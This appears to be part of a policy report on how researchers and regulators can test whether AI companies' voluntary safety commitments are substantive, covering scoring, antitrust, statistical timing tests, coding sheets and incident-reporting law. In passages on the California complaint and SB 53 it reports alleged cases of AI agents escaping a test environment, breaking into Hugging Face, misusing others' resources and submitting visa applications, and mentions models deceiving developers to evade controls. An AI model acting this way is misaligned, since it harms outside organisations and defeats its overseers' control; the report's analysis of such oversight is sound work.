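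A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues did not count news reports or outsiders' tests, so their scores reflect what companies chose to publish. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its models from thieves. Some requirements also suited certain companies badly, such as securing model weights at a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

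The scores measure only whether a company's conduct matched its promise, so they can also make the commitments look more effective than they were. When Wang and colleagues searched for evidence with an AI tool, they asked it for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. A company could therefore score well for something it was already doing.

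The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and had signed in July. Membership might have encouraged them to keep their promises. But they were also among the largest and best-known developers, with more staff to run safety tests and publish the results, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

The July wording also left room for excuses. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any available at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have argued that its models were exempt. The White House changed the wording for the companies that joined in September, so that it applied to models more powerful than each company's own best.

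Wang and colleagues recommend that companies promise specific actions, say what would count as proof, and publish a report within six months. The 2023 commitments did not provide for monitoring. The White House accord of 2026 calls for an outside assessor, but similar scoring would require the assessor's findings to be public.

### What competitors may do to one another

If a company breaks a joint promise, its competitors have few legal ways to punish it. American antitrust law aims to stop competitors from acting together against customers or other companies. According to Lenox, it restricts boycotts and fines, and it bars competitors from jointly raising a company's costs for ignoring their safety code. Some antitrust experts worry that large companies use such codes to drive out cheaper rivals.

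The law still leaves room for joint safety work. The FTC describes how American officials became more receptive to self-regulation as they came to understand its benefits. Companies can usually write standards, share warnings about a hazard and pay for inspections together. An agreement to slow down is riskier, because cartels typically aim to limit what companies produce.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar speeches are not enough to prove an agreement, since each executive could have reached the same view separately. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and the risk of one may discourage executives from discussing the details that would make a slowdown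 work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

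Guidance would make it easier for companies to talk to each other, but it would not let them punish a company that broke its commitment. Lenox suggests that governments could permit some forms of joint punishment, but warns that companies might use the permission to fix prices or keep out new competitors. A company can set conditions for its own suppliers without such permission. Anthropic does this with its rules for outside testers, and chemical manufacturers made similar demands of their distributors.

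## How can regulators and researchers tell substance from reputation management?

Researchers can examine when a company made a commitment, what the commitment says and what the company did afterwards. A commitment can do well on one test and badly on another. The first American Responsible Care codes were vague, and nobody outside the companies checked them, yet members' plants probably had fewer accidents. Regulators can apply the same tests with better evidence, because they can demand internal documents and penalise false claims.

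### Did commitments cluster after the failure?

The timing test shows whether companies make more commitments after a rival's failure than at other times. Because almost every commitment follows some failure, the researcher has to start from a fixed list of failures and decide in advance how long to watch competitors after each one.

The result can depend on how long after a failure a researcher counts commitments. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so a 60-day count would miss it and a 90-day count would include it. A researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing the dates could get either result.

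Even with fixed rules, some clusters will be coincidences. Suppose the companies in an industry together make one commitment a month on average, at random times. The chance of exactly k commitments in a given month is e^(−1) / k!, or 37 percent for none, 37 percent for one, 18 percent for two and 6 percent for three, leaving about 1.9 percent for four or more. Four commitments in the month after an accident would therefore be surprising if the accident had no effect.

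Four commitments in the month after an accident would be less surprising to a researcher who had examined five accidents. The chance that at least one of the five was followed by four or more commitments within a month is 1 − 0.981^5, or about 9 percent. If the researcher wrote up only the accident with the cluster, readers would not know about the other four. Requiring at least five commitments would lower the 9 percent chance to about 2 percent.

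These figures assume that companies act independently, but they often publish commitments at the same summits and before the same hearings. Suppose one month in six averages 3.5 commitments and the others average 0.5. The overall average is still one a month, but the chance of four or more in a given month rises to about 8 percent, and the chance of at least one such cluster after five accidents rises to about 34 percent. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring how much commitments cluster in months without a failure, and by counting a joint statement once, not once per signatory.

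### Separating a rival's failure from other causes

A cluster can be too large for coincidence and still have nothing to do with the rival. The company may have had its own failure, or legislators may have been drafting a law. A hazard model, which medical researchers use to study what makes patients fall ill sooner, can estimate these influences together. One simple version is

h = h₀ × e^(aR + bF + cL)

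Here h is the rate at which a company makes commitments, and h₀ is its rate in quiet times. R is 1 for a fixed period after a rival's failure, F is 1 for the same period after the company learns of a failure of its own, and L is 1 while a relevant law is pending. Each is 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the records of many companies over many months.

Suppose h₀ is 0.05 a month, or one commitment every 20 months, and the estimates are a = 0.4, b = 1.1 and c = 0.7. A rival's failure then multiplies the rate by about 1.5, the company's own failure by 3 and a pending law by 2. When all three apply, the rate is nine times as high. A researcher who recorded only the rival's failure would attribute the whole ninefold increase to it.

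Researchers need to record exact dates. When Anthropic began its search on 23 July 2026, R was 1 and F was 0, because it did not yet know of any break-in by its own models. When it published its promises a week later, both were 1. A researcher who recorded only the month could not tell that F had changed between the search and the promises.

Pending laws also make the effect of a rival's failure harder to estimate, because the failure can lead to a law. The Bhopal disaster helped persuade Congress to pass the right-to-know law, which may in turn have influenced American chemical companies. If a model controls for pending laws, its estimate leaves out any effect that the failure had through them, but without that control the estimate also includes the effect of laws that legislators would have proposed anyway. Researchers can report both estimates, and can separate bills that legislators introduced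 before the failure from later ones.

Researchers can also control for outside influences by comparing companies that use the failed technology with companies that don't. After the Hugging Face break-in, the first group might be developers that ran cybersecurity tests with their models' safeguards reduced, and the second might be companies that make AI music or image generators. Both groups read the same news and faced the same Congress.

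Suppose ten companies close to a failure made two commitments in the three months before it and eight in the three months after, while ten distant companies went from two to five. Being close to the failure then accounts for about three of the close group's six additional commitments. The failure's true effect may be larger, because it may also have worried the distant companies. If commitments had risen equally in both groups, the comparison could not show whether the failure had damaged the whole industry's reputation or had no effect.

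These methods need more cases than a young industry has. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If each made 0.05 commitments a month, the six would make 0.9 in three months, and a rival's failure that raised the rate by half would add 0.45. A researcher would need about 18 such failures before the extra commitments were twice the typical random variation. For AI, dated documents from a few companies are likely to be more informative than a regression.

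### What does the promise commit a company to?

The content test needs a coding sheet, a fixed list of questions that a researcher answers for every commitment. The table applies an eight-question sheet to three joint commitments. The Christchurch Call was a broad pledge by governments and companies, so the table covers the nine steps that the companies published with it. For the accord, the table relies on Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the text.

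| Question | Responsible Care codes (US, 1989) | Christchurch steps (2019) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | Partly; one code overlapped with a 1985 programme and a 1986 law | Partly; the companies had a joint forum from 2017 | Partly; two signatories had already arranged outside reviews |
| Does it address the fault that occurred? | Yes, in two of the six codes | Yes, but loosely | Yes, in one clause |
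| Can outsiders measure whether companies kept it? | No | Mostly not | Partly; they can see whether a company hires an auditor |
| Does it have dates? | No; a deadline came in 1996 | No | No; the companies added some in December |
| Would an unsafe company find it too expensive? | No | No | Only if the audit is demanding |
| Do outsiders check it? | No | No | Yes, through an auditor |
| Is there a penalty for breaking it? | Expulsion, in theory | No | No |
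| Is it hard to reverse? | Partly; a company would have to leave its trade association | No | No |

The accord does best on outside checks, but the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. An auditor could approve a weak monitoring system because it worked as designed. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

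A commitment can improve after companies sign it, so researchers should code each version separately. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to a timetable in early December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The accord now deserves a "partly" for dates rather than a "yes", because it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

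Judging whether a commitment addresses the fault also requires knowing what share of commitments concern the same subject when there has been no recent failure. If a fifth of AI companies' commitments normally concern cybersecurity, one cybersecurity commitment after a break-in is weak evidence that the break-in influenced it. If three companies each made a commitment and all three concerned cybersecurity, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.8 percent (0.2³), provided the companies had not copied one another.

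Some of the answers in the table are debatable, so two people should code each text separately and report how often they agree. Ideally, neither should know which company wrote the text or what had happened beforehand. Two coders who answered "yes" half the time at random would agree on 50 percent of questions, so 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Coders can still disagree when the questions are copied from the commitment itself. Wang and colleagues took their criteria for the 2023 White House pledges word for word from the text, so a vague pledge produced a vague criterion, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children.

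The answers on the coding sheet show how easily the public could find out if a company broke its word. Their total shouldn't be treated as a safety score, because the Responsible Care codes do poorly in the table but probably reduced accidents.

### Did anything change?

The basic conduct test compares the change among companies that made the commitment with the change among those that did not:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

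Li and colleagues used this comparison to study outside audits in the chemical industry. Their unadjusted figures give an increase of 0.5 accidents a year, (3.8 − 3.2) − (6.0 − 5.9), but the adjusted effect was not significant.

Researchers often lack data from before an industry started regulating itself. Barnett and King cite a 2000 review that found only one study in the management literature that had measured conditions both before and after self-regulation began. It concerned hotels at Niagara Falls, whose owners had agreed to limit development that would spoil the view. Nearby hotels became more likely to survive.

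The AI companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of January 2027 to set their minimum standards, so outside researchers could test their models now and repeat the same tests later. Choosing a comparison group will be harder, because most leading American developers signed. Researchers could compare signatories with developers in other countries, or use differences in timing. If one company's auditor starts work in January and another's in June, the second company can serve as a comparison for the first until June.

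Incident counts can mislead because a company that monitors its models better will find more incidents. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year and detects 30 percent of them, so it reports 6. The next year it has 12 and detects 75 percent, so it reports 9. Incidents have fallen by 40 percent, but reports have risen by 50 percent. Independent tests and reports from victims avoid some of this distortion because they don't depend on the company's monitoring. Hugging Face, for example, discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

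Even a clear improvement in conduct would not show why a company made the promise or whether a rival's failure influenced the decision.

### When a safety claim becomes deception

A company can face legal consequences for lying about whether it kept a voluntary promise. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and a false safety claim can be deceptive even if no law required the safety measure.

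In mid-October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

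*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the federal task force on AI. The task force agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. The accord has no penalties of its own, but the FTC could try to treat it as deception if a signatory falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

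The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares what OpenAI said with what it allegedly did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the break-in, the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

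In this case, researchers can compare OpenAI's promises with the incidents it disclosed, but a prosecutor can also find out what employees knew when the company made its public statements. Subpoenas could also produce dated drafts and board minutes that would show whether a company had planned a commitment before its rival failed.

Deception law works best against specific claims. Investigators can check a company's claim that it monitors every test, but "safety is our highest priority" is almost impossible to disprove. Promises about the future are also hard to prove deceptive, because the company may have sincerely intended to keep them when it made them.

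### Incident reports that the public cannot compare

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. These reports could give researchers a list of failures that does not depend on voluntary disclosure.

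The definition leaves out most of what happened in the summer of 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, lists four kinds of incident. Two involve death or bodily injury. A third involves harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

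The law therefore did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. This reduces paperwork, but it excludes near-accidents, which competitors could learn from with the least harm.

Researchers will also struggle to use the reports that companies do file, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but it will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so nobody outside the government could use it to compare a company that made a commitment with one that did not. The federal order on automated-driving crashes is more useful for such comparisons because the public can see which company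 had each crash.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a federal task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. An incident at Anthropic, in which a model being tested submitted visa applications, prompted the demand, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Because the government demanded these reports, any increase in disclosure by Anthropic's competitors will be poor evidence of voluntary action.

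### Making companies follow their own rules

SB 53 also makes large AI companies' safety policies legally binding. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a certain size must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company decides most of what the framework says.

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. If the company makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its own policy, but it would have to do so publicly. Researchers can also compare the dated versions from before and after a rival's failure.

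*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check what they say. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares similar laws passed in New York and Illinois with California's.

The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework rule. A company can also abandon a promise made only in a blog post without breaking this rule, because the promise is not part of its framework. A regulator who wants a promise to last should press the company to write it into the framework.

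The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The power to evaluate models matters as much as the fines, because it lets the Commission check a company's conduct without relying on what the company publishes.

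The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers on companies that lose control of a test. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests.

### Would companies promise less?

If regulators punish broken promises, companies may respond by making fewer of them. Lawyers might advise a company to keep its safety policy vague or to stop discussing catastrophic risks in public. This is a serious objection, and how much it matters depends on how often a sincere company would break its promises.

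Suppose a safety promise is worth 5 to a company and costs 2 to carry out. A sincere company spends the 2 but still breaks the promise one time in ten. An insincere company spends nothing and always breaks it. The regulator discovers and fines half of all broken promises. An insincere company expects to lose money by promising if the fine is above 10. A sincere one expects to gain if the fine is below 60, since 5 − 2 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 60) = 0. Any fine between 10 and 60 therefore discourages insincere promises without discouraging sincere ones.

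If a promise is so ambitious that even a sincere company would miss its goal half the time, the company stops making it once the fine reaches 12. That leaves almost no room between a fine that is too low and one that is too high. Punishing every missed target would therefore discourage the most ambitious promises first.

Regulators can reduce this problem by penalising companies for lying about their progress and treating honest failure more leniently. SB 53 does this only in part. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That would help a company in Anthropic's position after July 2026, when it published an early explanation of its incidents and later had to correct it. But the exception does not cover a company's failure to follow its own framework, so a cautious company has reason to promise only what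 it is sure it can do.

Such a company can't avoid the subject altogether, because the law requires it to publish a framework and say how it approaches each topic. Companies may also stop making some vague promises, but the public would lose little if nobody could have checked them.

Some Canadian chemical companies hesitated to sign the Responsible Care principles because they feared legal liability, but nearly all had signed before the principles became compulsory. The principles were general, however, and the companies might have hesitated longer to commit to numerical targets and deadlines.
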